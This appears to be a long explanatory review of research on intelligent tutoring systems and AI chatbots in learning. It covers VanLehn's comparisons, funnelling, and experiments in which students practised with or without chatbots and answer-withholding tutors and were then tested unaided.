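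| Type of tutoring | Number of comparisons | Average gain over no tutoring | Share statistically reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | 165 | 0.31 SD | 40% |
| Step-based | 28 | 0.76 SD | 68% |
| Substep-based | 26 | 0.40 SD | 54% |
| Human | 10 | 0.79 SD | 80% |

The figure for human tutors surprised many people, who had expected something nearer 2 SD, a number made famous by Benjamin Bloom's 1984 paper. VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, argues that the benefit of tutoring rises as the units of interaction get smaller, but levels off once the tutor responds to individual steps. VanLehn contrasts this with the common belief that the benefit keeps rising. In an example from LearnLab's *Interaction plateau*, a student doing physics homework should learn about as much with Andes as with a human tutor on an audio call, and more with either than with a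 website that only checks her final answer.

The rows in the table come from different sets of studies, so comparing them is risky. In 11 direct comparisons, substep-based programs came out 0.16 SD ahead of step-based ones on average, although step-based programs look almost twice as good in the table. None of those 11 differences was statistically reliable. Human tutors beat step-based programs by 0.21 SD over ten direct comparisons, and three of those differences were reliable. These results suggest that finer dialogue adds little once a tutor responds to each step, but they don't show that it does harm.

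A later review, *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), found a similar benefit, with a median gain of 0.66 SD over conventional teaching across 50 evaluations. But the gain depended heavily on whether the test was locally made or standardised. VanLehn's averages don't separate immediate tests from delayed ones. In one biology comparison that gave students both, the gains from a computer tutor and from human tutors each fell by almost half after one to two weeks.

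The phrase "step-by-step" can mislead because it covers two kinds of help. In a step-based tutor like Andes, the student takes each step and the program responds. She can ask for the next step, but by default she has to decide what it is. A chatbot can also walk her through a solution step by step, asking her to fill in a number at each stage, but then the chatbot chooses the steps. The 0.76 SD effect comes from tutors like Andes and isn't evidence for chatbots that work this way.

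What students do may affect their learning more than what the tutor does. Ranganathan, VanLehn and van de Sande (2014), in *What Do Students Do When Using a Step-Based Tutoring System?*, note that in studies of human tutoring, learning gains often correlate more strongly with the student's behaviour than with the tutor's. VanLehn et al. describe a study in which college students who took a larger part in the conversation with their tutor scored higher afterwards. Stronger students may have more to say, so this doesn't prove that talking caused the learning.

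### Questions that leave nothing to work out

Mathematics educators call it funnelling when a teacher asks narrower and narrower questions until the student can hardly fail to give the right answer. Guy Brousseau, a French researcher in mathematics education, described an extreme form and named it the Topaze effect, after a schoolmaster in a play by Marcel Pagnol. Topaze is dictating a sentence about sheep, "des moutons", to a boy who keeps leaving off the silent plural s. So he starts pronouncing it, "moutonsse", until the boy can write the letter down by ear without thinking about plurals.

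The ticket problem from earlier shows how this could happen with an AI tutor. Five tickets at 2 euros off cost as much as three full-price tickets and an 8-euro programme, and the student has to find the full price. The hard part is turning that sentence into an equation.

A funnelling tutor begins by telling the student to call the full price x. It asks what a ticket costs at 2 euros off, and she types x − 2. It asks what five of those cost, and she types 5(x − 2). It then asks what three full-price tickets and a programme cost, and she types 3x + 8. The tutor tells her to put an equals sign between the last two expressions, and she solves the equation. She has answered every question correctly in a few seconds. But the tutor chose the unknown, broke up the sentence and decided what was equal to what, and she'll have to do all of that herself in the next word problem.

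A better tutor asks her which two amounts are the same, and leaves her to write an equation. After a minute she comes up with 5x − 2 = 3x + 8. The tutor lets her find the mistake herself by asking her to work out what the five reduced tickets would cost if a full-price ticket cost 10 euros, and to compare that with the left side of her equation. She gets 40 and 48. She realises that she took off 2 euros once instead of five times, changes the left side to 5(x − 2), and finds that x = 9.

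The second tutor still helped a lot. It prompted her to look for an equality with its first question, and it exposed her mistake with a test price. But she built and repaired the equation herself. If she had stared at the problem for five minutes and written nothing, a worked example of a similar problem would probably have been better.

Both tutors withhold the answer and only ask questions and give small instructions. Someone scoring the transcripts by counting guiding questions might well prefer the first. The terms "funnelling" and "Topaze effect" describe how teachers and pupils talk, but they don't measure how much learning is lost. VanLehn's comparisons come closest to measuring it, but the substep-based tutors in them weren't necessarily funnelling.

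### Clicking through to the answer

Students can also avoid the thinking a task requires. Cognitive Tutors and similar programs gave hints in a fixed sequence. For 3(x − 4), the first might remind the student what a bracket means, the second might tell her to multiply both terms by 3, and the last, called the bottom-out hint, would tell her to type 3x − 12. Aleven and colleagues found that students often clicked through the earlier hints too quickly to read them, in order to reach the last one. Ryan Baker and colleagues, who observed classes using a Cognitive Tutor, counted this and rapid guessing as "gaming the system", and found that students who often did it learned less. Some may have done so because they were already lost.

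The developers of Cognitive Tutors responded by adding a delay before the bottom-out hint. Feng and colleagues use Aleven's work to explain the risk of doing this. Students overuse help that takes too little effort to get, but they give up on fixing their mistake if it takes too much. Another approach is to make skipping pointless. For example, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, built an AI tutor with a rule that students must get several problems in a row right before moving on.

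Going straight to the answer can be a legitimate way to use help. Feng and colleagues studied Chinese students preparing for the Zhongkao, the entrance exam for senior high school. They interviewed students, watched them work and had 12 of them use a new AI tutor at home for 12 days. Students resisted questioning that they couldn't skip, and often looked at the final answer first. Some did this to find out whether they had gone wrong, and then read only the step where their working differed. They were using the answer as feedback on an attempt they had already made. The study was very small and mostly recorded how students behaved, so it doesn't show that they learned more this way. But a log that records only "opened the answer at once" can't be used to distinguish these students from those who copy.

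### What should carry over to language models

The findings about memory should carry over to chatbots best, because they concern people rather than programs. Recalling a method a week later strengthens a student's memory of it, whether the prompt comes from a teacher, a flashcard or a chatbot. Beginners will still get overwhelmed by problems they can't start, and experts will still be bored by explanations they don't need. Students who clicked through three hints to reach an answer also have no obvious reason to be more patient with a chatbot, which can give it to them after one message.

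The effect sizes of earlier tutors may not apply to language models. VanLehn explains that the earlier programs needed experts to list the expected steps, both correct and mistaken, in advance. This worked for an essay on why the sky is blue, where a program could check for the right points about light. For an essay on why the blues are popular, a program could have helped only with grammar and spelling, because nobody can predict what a student will argue. A language model can discuss both essays, and it can make up a price to test whatever equation a student writes. But unless its developer adds a list of expected steps, it has to judge each step without one, so it might accept a wrong step or reject an unusual method that works.

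Many earlier tutors also kept an estimate of the student's skills. Without one, a chatbot can't easily reduce its help as the student improves.

Students mostly used the older programs in class or for assigned coursework, while they can ignore an AI tutor at home or barely use it. Delaying the last hint also made sense when the program was the easiest place to get the answer. A student who has to wait for an AI tutor's hint can now paste the problem into another chatbot.

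## Experiments that gave students an ordinary chatbot and then took it away

Researchers can test how an ordinary chatbot affects learning by letting some students practise with one, taking it away, and giving everyone the same unaided test. Three teams did this, one with school mathematics, one with fractions and reading, and one with programming. In all three experiments, people who had used a chatbot did worse on the test than those who had not. A fourth team asked undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic, and those with access to ChatGPT did better and were still ahead a week later.

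### Mathematics lessons in Turkey

Of these teams, only Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, worked in ordinary school lessons. They ran four 90-minute sessions in each of about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in grades nine to eleven took part, and the sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics.

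In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already covered and solved an example or two on the board. Pupils then worked through practice problems and finally sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only in the help pupils had during practice. The control classes had their textbooks and notes. The other classes also had laptops with one of two chat programs, GPT Base or GPT Tutor. Both programs ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released that year, and looked the same on screen, but the researchers had given them different prompts.

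The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* includes an example of each prompt. The one for GPT Base, the ordinary chatbot, was only a few sentences long. It gave GPT-4 the goal of tutoring the student through the problem, then added, "Please follow the student's instructions carefully." As a result, GPT Base usually gave pupils the answer when they asked for it.

The prompt for GPT Tutor, the version that withheld answers, was much longer. GPT-4 had to ask pupils to show their work and say where they were stuck before it helped. It had to start with as little information as possible and add more if they still struggled. It could confirm a correct answer but never give the full solution. The prompt also contained the solution and teachers' notes on likely mistakes. For the problem of finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, the teachers suggested starting with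 what the pupil knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and warned that some pupils would take the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3.

These are the results out of 100, with the estimated effect of each program added to the control group's average:

| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, the GPT Base pupils scored 17% lower than the control group. Because the average score was low, that gap is only about 5 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval about 1 to 10 points), or roughly 0.2 SD.

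For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from about 3 points below the control group to 2 points above it, so any harm or benefit was probably small. Pupils who used it scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice, but did no better once they were on their own.

GPT Base might have done harm by teaching pupils wrong methods or by saving them from doing the practice. Wrong methods were a real possibility in 2023. When the researchers sent GPT Base the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. If faulty reasoning had misled pupils, they should have done worse on the exam questions that matched the practice problems GPT-4 reasoned wrongly about, but Bastani and colleagues found no evidence of that.

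The study did find signs of copying. Pupils who read the chatbot's solution properly should notice an arithmetic slip more easily than a mistake in reasoning, yet both kinds of error lowered practice scores by about the same amount. The chat logs are also consistent with copying. Pupils using GPT Base asked for the answer or just pasted in the question in all but a small share of conversations. That share was much larger with GPT Tutor, whose users also sent more messages per problem.

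Today's models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so a repeat of the experiment would probably show a bigger practice gain for GPT Base. It wouldn't necessarily show less harm, because a pupil who copies a correct answer still skips the practice.

GPT Tutor withheld answers, but it also had the correct solutions and the teachers' notes, and GPT Base had neither. Comparing the two programs therefore doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers. A third program that had the solutions and was allowed to give them out would have shown how much of the difference came from withholding.

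Pupils misjudged both programs. Those with GPT Base did worse on the exam than they otherwise would have, but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, although the program had made no difference. A developer who asked these pupils to rate their session would have missed both results.

The exam came at the end of the same 90-minute session, so it measured what pupils could do minutes after practising, not what they retained. The loss might have grown over the following week, as it did for the students in Roediger and Karpicke's experiments who only reread their passage, or it might have faded by the next lesson. Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, hadn't expected AI to harm learning and thinks its long-term effects need much more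 research. The experiment also took place in a single school, when chatbots were still new to most pupils.

### Fractions, reading and giving up

Liu and colleagues gave their chatbot, which ran on GPT-5, the solution to each problem in advance to avoid wrong answers. A participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers ran three online experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, with 1,222 people in the United States. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, so the researchers could also count how often people gave up.

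These are the results on the three test problems that everyone did alone:

| | Solved, chatbot group | Solved, control group | Skipped, chatbot group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The chatbot group solved fewer problems and skipped more every time. All these differences are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in Experiment 2, which could easily be due to chance.

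The big gap in Experiment 1 is hard to trust because of how the researchers excluded participants. They wanted to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. But people in the chatbot group could pass this check by copying the chatbot's answers. The researchers dropped 41 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the chatbot group, including those who failed an attention check.

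Most of the 16-point difference may have come from the exclusions. If the same share of the chatbot group should have been excluded, about 42 such people stayed in. If those 42 solved 10% of the test problems, the other 143 people in the group solved about 71%, almost level with the control group's 73%. The 10% is a guess, and at 30% about half of the gap would remain.

Liu and colleagues fixed the uneven losses between groups in Experiment 2. They gave everyone three easy fraction problems before the chatbot appeared and dropped people who got all of them wrong. This time they lost similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% and 12.9%. The gap shrank to 6 points, or 0.19 SD (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36). This is a much better estimate than the first one, and it is close to the loss in the Turkish classes.

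The test closely resembled the practice. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to a practice problem. People in the control group had worked it out by hand a few minutes earlier, while many in the chatbot group had probably copied the answer. So the fraction experiments show that people who do a problem themselves are better at doing it again shortly afterwards, but not whether this transfers to other kinds of problems.

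The way the chatbot disappeared may also have affected the results. The instructions mentioned that it wouldn't be available for some problems, but not which ones. People who had been getting answers in seconds suddenly had to do fractions by hand, for a fixed payment, and some may have been annoyed. In Experiment 2 the researchers gave the control group a sidebar too, with worked solutions to the three easy problems, and removed it at the same moment. This made the change on screen similar, but losing three examples they had already seen was a much smaller loss than losing a program that does all the work.

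The reading experiment makes me-too explanations based on missed practice less convincing.

Participants answered five multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts, with or without the chatbot, and then three more alone. On those last three, the chatbot group scored 13 points lower. People learn little about reading from five questions, so the control group can't have gained much skill that the chatbot group missed. It seems more likely that the chatbot group had stopped trying as hard. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, and the chatbot group's extra skips alone could account for about half of the gap.

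Less effort is still a drawback of using the chatbot, and Liu and colleagues put persistence in the title of their paper, but it isn't the same as having learned less. Someone who missed the practice will still lack it the next day, whereas someone who was fed up may be fine after a short break. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get instant answers start to expect tasks to take seconds, which makes unaided work feel harder, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. They didn't test either idea. Paying people for correct answers, or giving the test a day later, would help to show whether they had lost skill or patience.

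### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something they might need at work. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio. Trio is a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that do other work while they wait for something such as a download.

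The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. They all got starter code and a short explanation of the ideas involved. One group also had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. The engineers then took a quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, a difference of 0.74 SD. This gap of 17 percentage points is much larger than the one in the Turkish classes, where a 17% fall came to about 5 points. With only 52 people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD.

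The engineers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Engineers without AI ran into more errors during the task, including errors in how they used Trio, and had to fix them themselves. In its summary of the research, Anthropic suggests that this is how they got better at debugging. That explanation fits older research on desirable difficulties. As in the other two teams' experiments, the quiz came within minutes of the task, so nobody knows how much either group remembered a week later.

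### Undergraduates who learned more with ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, and they did test people a week later. Their participants were 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a US college where more than 80% of students already used AI.

The researchers randomly assigned each student to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR. Students knew very little at the start, getting 30% of the questions right on a first multiple-choice test. They then had up to 35 minutes to study their topic and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Everyone got a link to a short introductory text. The control group could use Google, Wikipedia and the college library's website but no AI tools. The other group could also use AI, and had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, already open on their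 screens.

Straight afterwards, everyone answered five new multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later, they answered ten more and wrote another essay on the same topic, again without help. The researchers hadn't told them there would be more tests, and hardly anyone had studied in between.

On the immediate test, the control group got 56.3% of the questions right, and students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher, a gain of 0.27 SD. A week later, the control group scored 49.5% and the AI group scored 5.1 points higher, so about 76% of the gain in points had lasted. The second gain was also 0.27 SD because scores varied less on the second test, which was longer.

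Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals from just above zero to about 0.5 SD, so the 76% is very rough. The averages also include the third of students in the AI group who never used the ChatGPT account. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the effect on students who used ChatGPT because they had access was about 0.4 SD on both tests.

Proctors' observations and students' own admissions showed that 4.9% of the control group cheated on the immediate test, and the rate was 12.6 percentage points higher in the AI group. Contractor and Reyes calculate that cheating could account for at most about a third of the immediate gain. Cheating is a less likely explanation for the gain a week later, when neither group had access to AI.

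The essays followed a different pattern from the tests. ChatGPT barely changed the quality of students' essays while they had access to it. A week later, when everyone wrote without it, graders gave the AI group higher marks for style and clarity (by 0.30 SD) and for relevance (by 0.26 SD). The AI group also scored higher on accuracy, evidence, organisation and overall, but those differences could be due to chance.

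It isn't obvious why the AI group learned more. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task. The AI group spent a smaller share of that time on writing and a larger share on reading and searching, but the difference was only four or five percentage points, or less than two minutes, which seems too little to explain the whole gain. The AI group also enjoyed the task more. Perhaps ChatGPT's explanations were clearer than what the control group found on the web, or better addressed what confused each student.

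Stronger students seemed to benefit more. The estimated gain was 0.06 SD for the quarter of students with the lowest scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam, and reached 0.40 SD in the second-highest quarter. Each quarter contains only about fifty students, so these estimates are uncertain, but they are a reason not to assume that a weaker school pupil would gain as much as the average Middlebury student did.

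These students also judged the effect of AI more accurately than the Turkish pupils did. Those in the AI group thought it had raised their scores by 3.8 points on average, close to the 5.1 that the researchers measured. Students in the control group, who had to imagine the effect, guessed 25 points.

### Asking for explanations and asking for answers

Contractor and Reyes also used a language model to classify each student's conversations with ChatGPT by whether ChatGPT had worked with the student or done the work for them. Of the users, 49% mostly asked it to explain things and 32% mostly used it to draft or edit their essays. The rest did both or went off topic.

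The table compares these two kinds of user with the control group, in SD:

| | Sought explanations | Had text written |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | +0.44 | +0.33 |
| Test a week later | +0.29 | +0.19 |
| Essay written with AI | +0.05 | +0.54 |
| Essay written alone a week later | +0.22 | +0.02 |

Students who had the chatbot write text for them handed in much better essays, but the advantage was gone a week later when they had to write alone. Students who had asked it for explanations wrote ordinary essays at first and somewhat better ones a week later. This pattern would illustrate the difference between performance and learning, but there were only about 36 students in one group and 23 in the other, and every result from a week later could be due to chance.

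The two groups scored similarly on the tests. Even the students who had ChatGPT write for them scored somewhat higher than the control group, so this experiment shows no sign that handing over the writing harmed their knowledge of the topic.

The difference between kinds of use was clearer in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. The 61% of chatbot users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%, and skipped 5%.

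Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and found six ways that engineers used the assistant. Engineers who had it write all the code, gradually handed all the work over to it, or kept asking it to fix their errors averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Those who asked only conceptual questions, asked for explanations along with code, or had it write code and then asked about that code averaged between 65% and 86%. Together, the engineers in these last three groups scored about 69%, roughly the same as the group that had no AI.

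These studies don't establish that asking for explanations helps people learn, because none of the researchers randomly assigned people to a way of using AI. People chose for themselves, and those who ask for explanations may be more interested, more patient or better at the subject to begin with.

Liu and colleagues' data show how misleading such comparisons can be. The remaining 12% of the chatbot group said they never used the chatbot, and they solved 89% of the test problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group. The chatbot can't have taught them anything, so they were probably more able or more determined than average, even though the groups' scores on the three easy problems at the start didn't differ significantly.

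The control group must also include people who would have ignored the chatbot or asked it for hints, so comparing the answer-seekers with the whole group is slightly unfair. If the chatbot made no difference to those who ignored it or asked for hints, the would-be answer-seekers in the control group must have solved about 75% of the problems, given the group's overall average of 77%. The answer-seekers' loss would then be about 10 points, not 12. This small correction assumes that hints neither helped nor harmed, which the experiment can't confirm.

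The comparison among Shen and Tamkin's engineers is weaker still. Only two people followed the best-scoring pattern, writing code with AI and then asking about it, and no pattern had more than seven. The researchers also used the quiz results to divide the patterns into low-scoring and high-scoring groups, which guaranteed a large gap between them. Difficulty with Trio may have led some engineers both to rely more on the assistant and to score badly. Anthropic's summary doesn't claim that the patterns caused the scores.

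Researchers could settle this by randomly telling some people to ask only for explanations and others to ask for solutions, or by building a chatbot for each purpose. The two programs in the Turkish classes come closest to this in the four teams' work. Pupils didn't choose between them, so the 5-point difference in exam scores can't come from keener pupils picking the better tool. The difference shows that a chatbot's design can change what pupils can do afterwards, though not which part of the design was responsible.

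### Why the results differ

According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the trials suggest that the effect of AI on learning depends on how people and AI divide the mental work, not on the technology itself. This fits most of the evidence, but the students at Middlebury who handed over their writing still did well on the tests. The effect seems to depend more specifically on whether the AI does the work being tested.

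In the mathematics experiments, the chatbot did the work that students needed to practise for the test, just as it does when it expands a bracket for an algebra student. If a student is studying carbon capture and ChatGPT drafts a paragraph on its costs, she misses some practice at writing paragraphs. But the test asks about carbon capture, and she'll probably read the draft, so ChatGPT gives her information as well as saving her work. The programmers were somewhere in between, since they had to learn new ideas and also practise using them.

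This would explain why the same students could gain on the tests and not on the essays. It also fits the pattern Contractor and Reyes see across other experiments, where losses often come from settings in which AI could do the practice for the learner. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A direct test would need the same students to use the same chatbot for two kinds of task, such as solving equations and learning about a topic.

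Incentives probably matter too, but they don't fully explain why the studies' results differ. Liu and colleagues' participants received a fixed payment, so they had little reason to do more than copy. At Middlebury, each correct test answer and each point for essay quality earned a ticket in a draw for 30 prizes of 100 dollars. The prizes averaged only about 14 dollars a student, but they rewarded knowing the material. The Turkish pupils had the most at stake, since the exam counted towards their grades, and they still lost ground with GPT Base. However, their practice scores also counted, which gave them a good reason to copy.

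The control groups don't easily explain the difference in results, because the groups with less help, which should have been easier to beat, did better. Liu and colleagues' control groups had almost no help during practice beyond seeing the correct solution after a mistake, and they beat the chatbot users. The control group at Middlebury had Google, Wikipedia and a library, and did worse than the chatbot users. Working alone may be most of what a person needs to learn fractions, as long as somebody shows the right answer afterwards, but a student can't work out how CRISPR functions just by thinking about it.

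The participants also differed. The undergraduates had good grades and plenty of experience with AI, and more of them asked ChatGPT to explain concepts than to do anything else. The Turkish pupils were younger, used a new kind of program, and mostly asked GPT Base for answers. The results could therefore differ between the two groups even if the task were the same.

The experiments also differ in when they tested students, which makes their results especially hard to combine. Only Contractor and Reyes gave a delayed test. The losses in the other experiments might well have lasted a week if they came from missed practice, but they might have faded within hours if they came from irritation at losing the chatbot.

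Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that wider use of AI would raise learning overall. Their students had little else to do in the lab, so those with ChatGPT spent as long on the topic as those without it. At home, a student can use the same tool to finish early. A student who learns a little more per minute with ChatGPT, but studies for ten minutes instead of thirty, will probably learn less. Contractor and Reyes compare the students who used ChatGPT to write text with students in research by Strömberg and colleagues, whose homework scores rose with AI while their exam scores fell.

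## Experiments with tutors designed to withhold the answer

The Turkish pupils who used GPT Tutor, which withheld the full solution, did about as well on the exam as pupils with textbooks. Other researchers have since tested tutors that guide students in different ways, and some report gains on unaided tests. Most of these gains are small or uncertain, and students took most of the tests on the same day they practised.

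### A school trial with a test a week later

Oreopoulos and colleagues ran by far the largest of these experiments in March 2026 in 20 schools in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. Almost 7,000 pupils in grades six to eight spent one lesson of about 50 minutes on NUMI, a mathematics program built for the study. Each pupil watched a short video on one of two topics for their grade, such as percentages or dividing fractions. They then practised on Exercise 1 and, if they had time, a harder Exercise 2.

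About a week later, 90% of the pupils took a four-question test without help. Two questions covered the topic they had practised, one for each exercise, and the other two covered the topic they hadn't. If the tutor had only made them more confident or more careful, they should have done better on both topics.

NUMI had a version without AI, in which pupils who got a question wrong saw a worked solution. The AI version added a tutor instructed never to reveal the final answer. When a pupil didn't know how to begin and asked for help, the tutor offered her two possible first steps, one correct and one based on a likely misconception, and asked her to choose. After her first mistake, it named the probable misunderstanding and led her through the solution, checking each step with a small question. After later mistakes, the program alternated between this guidance and letting her read the worked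 solution, so she didn't have to wait long to see answers that the tutor withheld.

The researchers also tested a mastery rule, which required half of the pupils in each version to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The rest could move on after trying one. The researchers expected the rule to make the tutor more useful, because a pupil who has to get the next question right has a reason to understand the last one.

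These are the averages for Exercise 1, together with the scores a week later on the two questions about the practised topic:

| | Questions done | Answered correctly | Got three in a row | Minutes spent | Score a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no rule | 5.2 | 2.2 | 30% | 9.0 | 39.0% |
| AI only | 4.2 | 2.1 | 28% | 10.6 | 37.0% |
| Rule only | 9.8 | 3.5 | 58% | 15.7 | 37.0% |
| AI and rule | 6.9 | 3.2 | 57% | 16.9 | 39.2% |

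Pupils who had both the tutor and the rule spent nearly eight minutes longer on the exercise than pupils who had neither, but scored almost exactly the same a week later. Because of chance variation, the experiment could have missed a difference of about three points in either direction.

Oreopoulos and colleagues emphasise a more favourable comparison. Among pupils who had to follow the rule, those with AI got the Exercise 1 question right 40.2% of the time, compared with 37.0% for those without it. This gain of about three points (roughly 0.07 SD) has a confidence interval from just below zero to about 6.5 points. Both groups scored about 34% on the matching question from the unpractised topic, which suggests that the tutor helped pupils with the material itself.

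The researchers have good reasons to focus on this comparison. Nearly everyone reached Exercise 1, whereas the tutor and the rule both affected who reached Exercise 2. The comparison is also a fair estimate of what the tutor adds to a program that already has the rule. But a school choosing between the four versions would also want to know whether the tutor and the rule together worked better than the plain program, and there is little evidence that they did.

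A week after the lesson, pupils with neither AI nor the rule scored 39.0% on the topic they had practised and 33.6% on the other one. The lesson's practice was therefore worth about five points, not much more than the three-point gain. Perhaps no tutor could have added much in 50 minutes.

The tutor's gain came entirely from the topics the researchers classed as more difficult, where it was 5.9 points. They take this as a sign that the tutor helped pupils reason. However, pupils without AI scored 44% on the test questions for these topics and only 30% on those for the supposedly easier ones, so difficulty may not explain the gain.

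### Why three in a row did not mean more learning

Without the AI tutor, the mastery rule nearly doubled both the number of questions pupils did and the share who got three in a row right, but their scores a week later didn't rise.

Some pupils probably got three in a row by luck. A pupil who has a 50% chance of getting each question right, and never improves, has a 25% chance of getting three in a row at some point in five questions and a 51% chance in ten. The real shares of pupils who got three in a row were 30% when they did about five questions and 58% when they did about ten. The comparison is rough, because real pupils differ in ability and stop when they reach the target, but extra attempts could account for much of the increase even if nobody learned from them.

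The extra questions may also have taught little. The rule added 4.6 questions per pupil but only 1.2 correct answers, so pupils got about 27% of the additional questions right, compared with 43% in the group without the rule. Most of these questions must have gone to struggling pupils. They could read a worked solution after each mistake, but they did not have to read it properly before trying the next question.

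Even pupils who understood the method may have forgotten it within a week, because the rule had them repeat one type of question until they succeeded. The students who found volumes one shape at a time practised in a similar way, and they did worse a week later.

The rule also made pupils less likely to attempt Exercise 2. Only 56% of those who had to follow it did, compared with 78% of the others. But this can't be the main reason the rule didn't improve results, because it didn't improve them on the Exercise 1 question either.

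### What the tutor changed after a mistake

The AI tutor made the biggest difference just after a pupil had got something wrong. Among pupils who had to follow the rule, those with AI got their next attempt right 40% of the time, compared with 32% for those without it. They needed an average of 2.2 further attempts to reach a correct answer, compared with 3.2 for those without AI. But they took longer to reach it, 8.2 minutes compared with 5.3, because the tutor talked them through the problem while the other pupils tried again.

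These results measure performance, since the tutor was still available. A pupil who got one question wrong could recover on the next by asking the tutor how to start it. Oreopoulos and colleagues estimate that these hints explain most of the improvement between the first and second questions. Between the second and third questions, pupils with AI were 9.4 percentage points more likely to recover from a mistake. About 5.9 points of that difference remained after the most cautious adjustment for the hints.

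The comparison isn't fully randomised either. Pupils with AI made fewer mistakes, so those who did make one may have been weaker than their counterparts without AI, or stuck on something harder. This would make the tutor look less effective than it was.

Pupils did use the tutor. Those who had AI and the rule went through an average of 2.3 guided solutions, and 42% typed at least one message containing some mathematics. NUMI started these conversations itself. Khanmigo, by contrast, waits for pupils to ask, and many pupils in long trials made little use of it.

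The slowness was partly due to a technical fault. Heavy traffic slowed the website early in the week, which affected the AI version more because it exchanged more messages with the server. The tutor's gain, three points overall, was 4.5 points on days without delays and 2.6 points on the others, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Having students correct their own mistakes

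*Turning Errors into Successes*, from November 2026, focuses on this moment after a mistake. The researchers recruited 400 American adults online who had just failed to write an equation for a fence with one side missing. Participants then practised on three other fence problems, one with a gate, one with internal dividers, and one with materials at different prices.

After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also saw a general explanation and a diagram. A third group saw all of this and, when they were wrong, two or three sentences written by a language model about their particular error.

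The last group talked to an AI tutor that had the correct equation and the general explanation but was instructed to withhold the answer and ask guiding questions. If a participant still hadn't produced a correct equation after six replies, the tutor gave the equation and explained it.

One problem gave 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate, and a participant wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the total would be without a gate, and she corrected the left side to 2x + 2y. When it asked how the gate changed the equation, she removed a whole side of the yard again. It then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just 10 feet of it, and she wrote 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. With questions like these, the tutor helped participants reach a correct equation after 64% of their errors.

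A few minutes later, everyone took a test without help. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems. Another repeated the missing-side question from the start of the study, and the last combined several features.

| Feedback during practice | Minutes of practice | Harder versions of practice problems | Missing side | Several features combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 6.8 | 41% | 66% | 46% |
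| General explanation | 6.8 | 48% | 64% | 41% |
| General and personalised explanation | 7.3 | 42% | 60% | 36% |
| Questioning tutor | 13.3 | 54% | 66% | 42% |

The group with the questioning tutor scored 9 points (0.24 SD) higher on the harder versions of the practice problems than the average of the two groups with explanations. The confidence interval ran from barely above zero to about 0.5 SD. The researchers had predicted no benefit, so they can't have been looking for this result. The tutor made no clear difference on the other two questions.

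The personalised explanations had no measurable benefit, as people who got them scored 42%, about the same as people who saw only the correct answer. This is surprising because one of the main attractions of a language model is that it can respond to a student's particular error. But participants got the personalised explanation in addition to the general one, so they may have had too much to read, or may already have found what they needed.

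The low score with personalised explanations also makes the questioning tutor look better. Its advantage over the general explanation alone was only 6 points, which could easily be chance with about 100 people in each group. The evidence that the tutor beats a good ready-made explanation is therefore weaker than the headline result suggests.

The conversation about the gate shows a possible reason the benefit didn't spread to other problems. The participant wrote each equation herself, but the tutor decided she should start with a fence without a gate and then deal with the gate, which comes close to funnelling. On the question that combined several features, nobody broke the problem up for her. The study can't confirm this explanation because it didn't compare styles of questioning.

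### Whether the extra time explains the gain

People with the questioning tutor practised for 13.3 minutes, nearly twice as long as everyone else, so they may have learned more just because they spent more time on the material. The other groups did three problems in about seven minutes, so with six more minutes they could have done nearly three more, with feedback each time.

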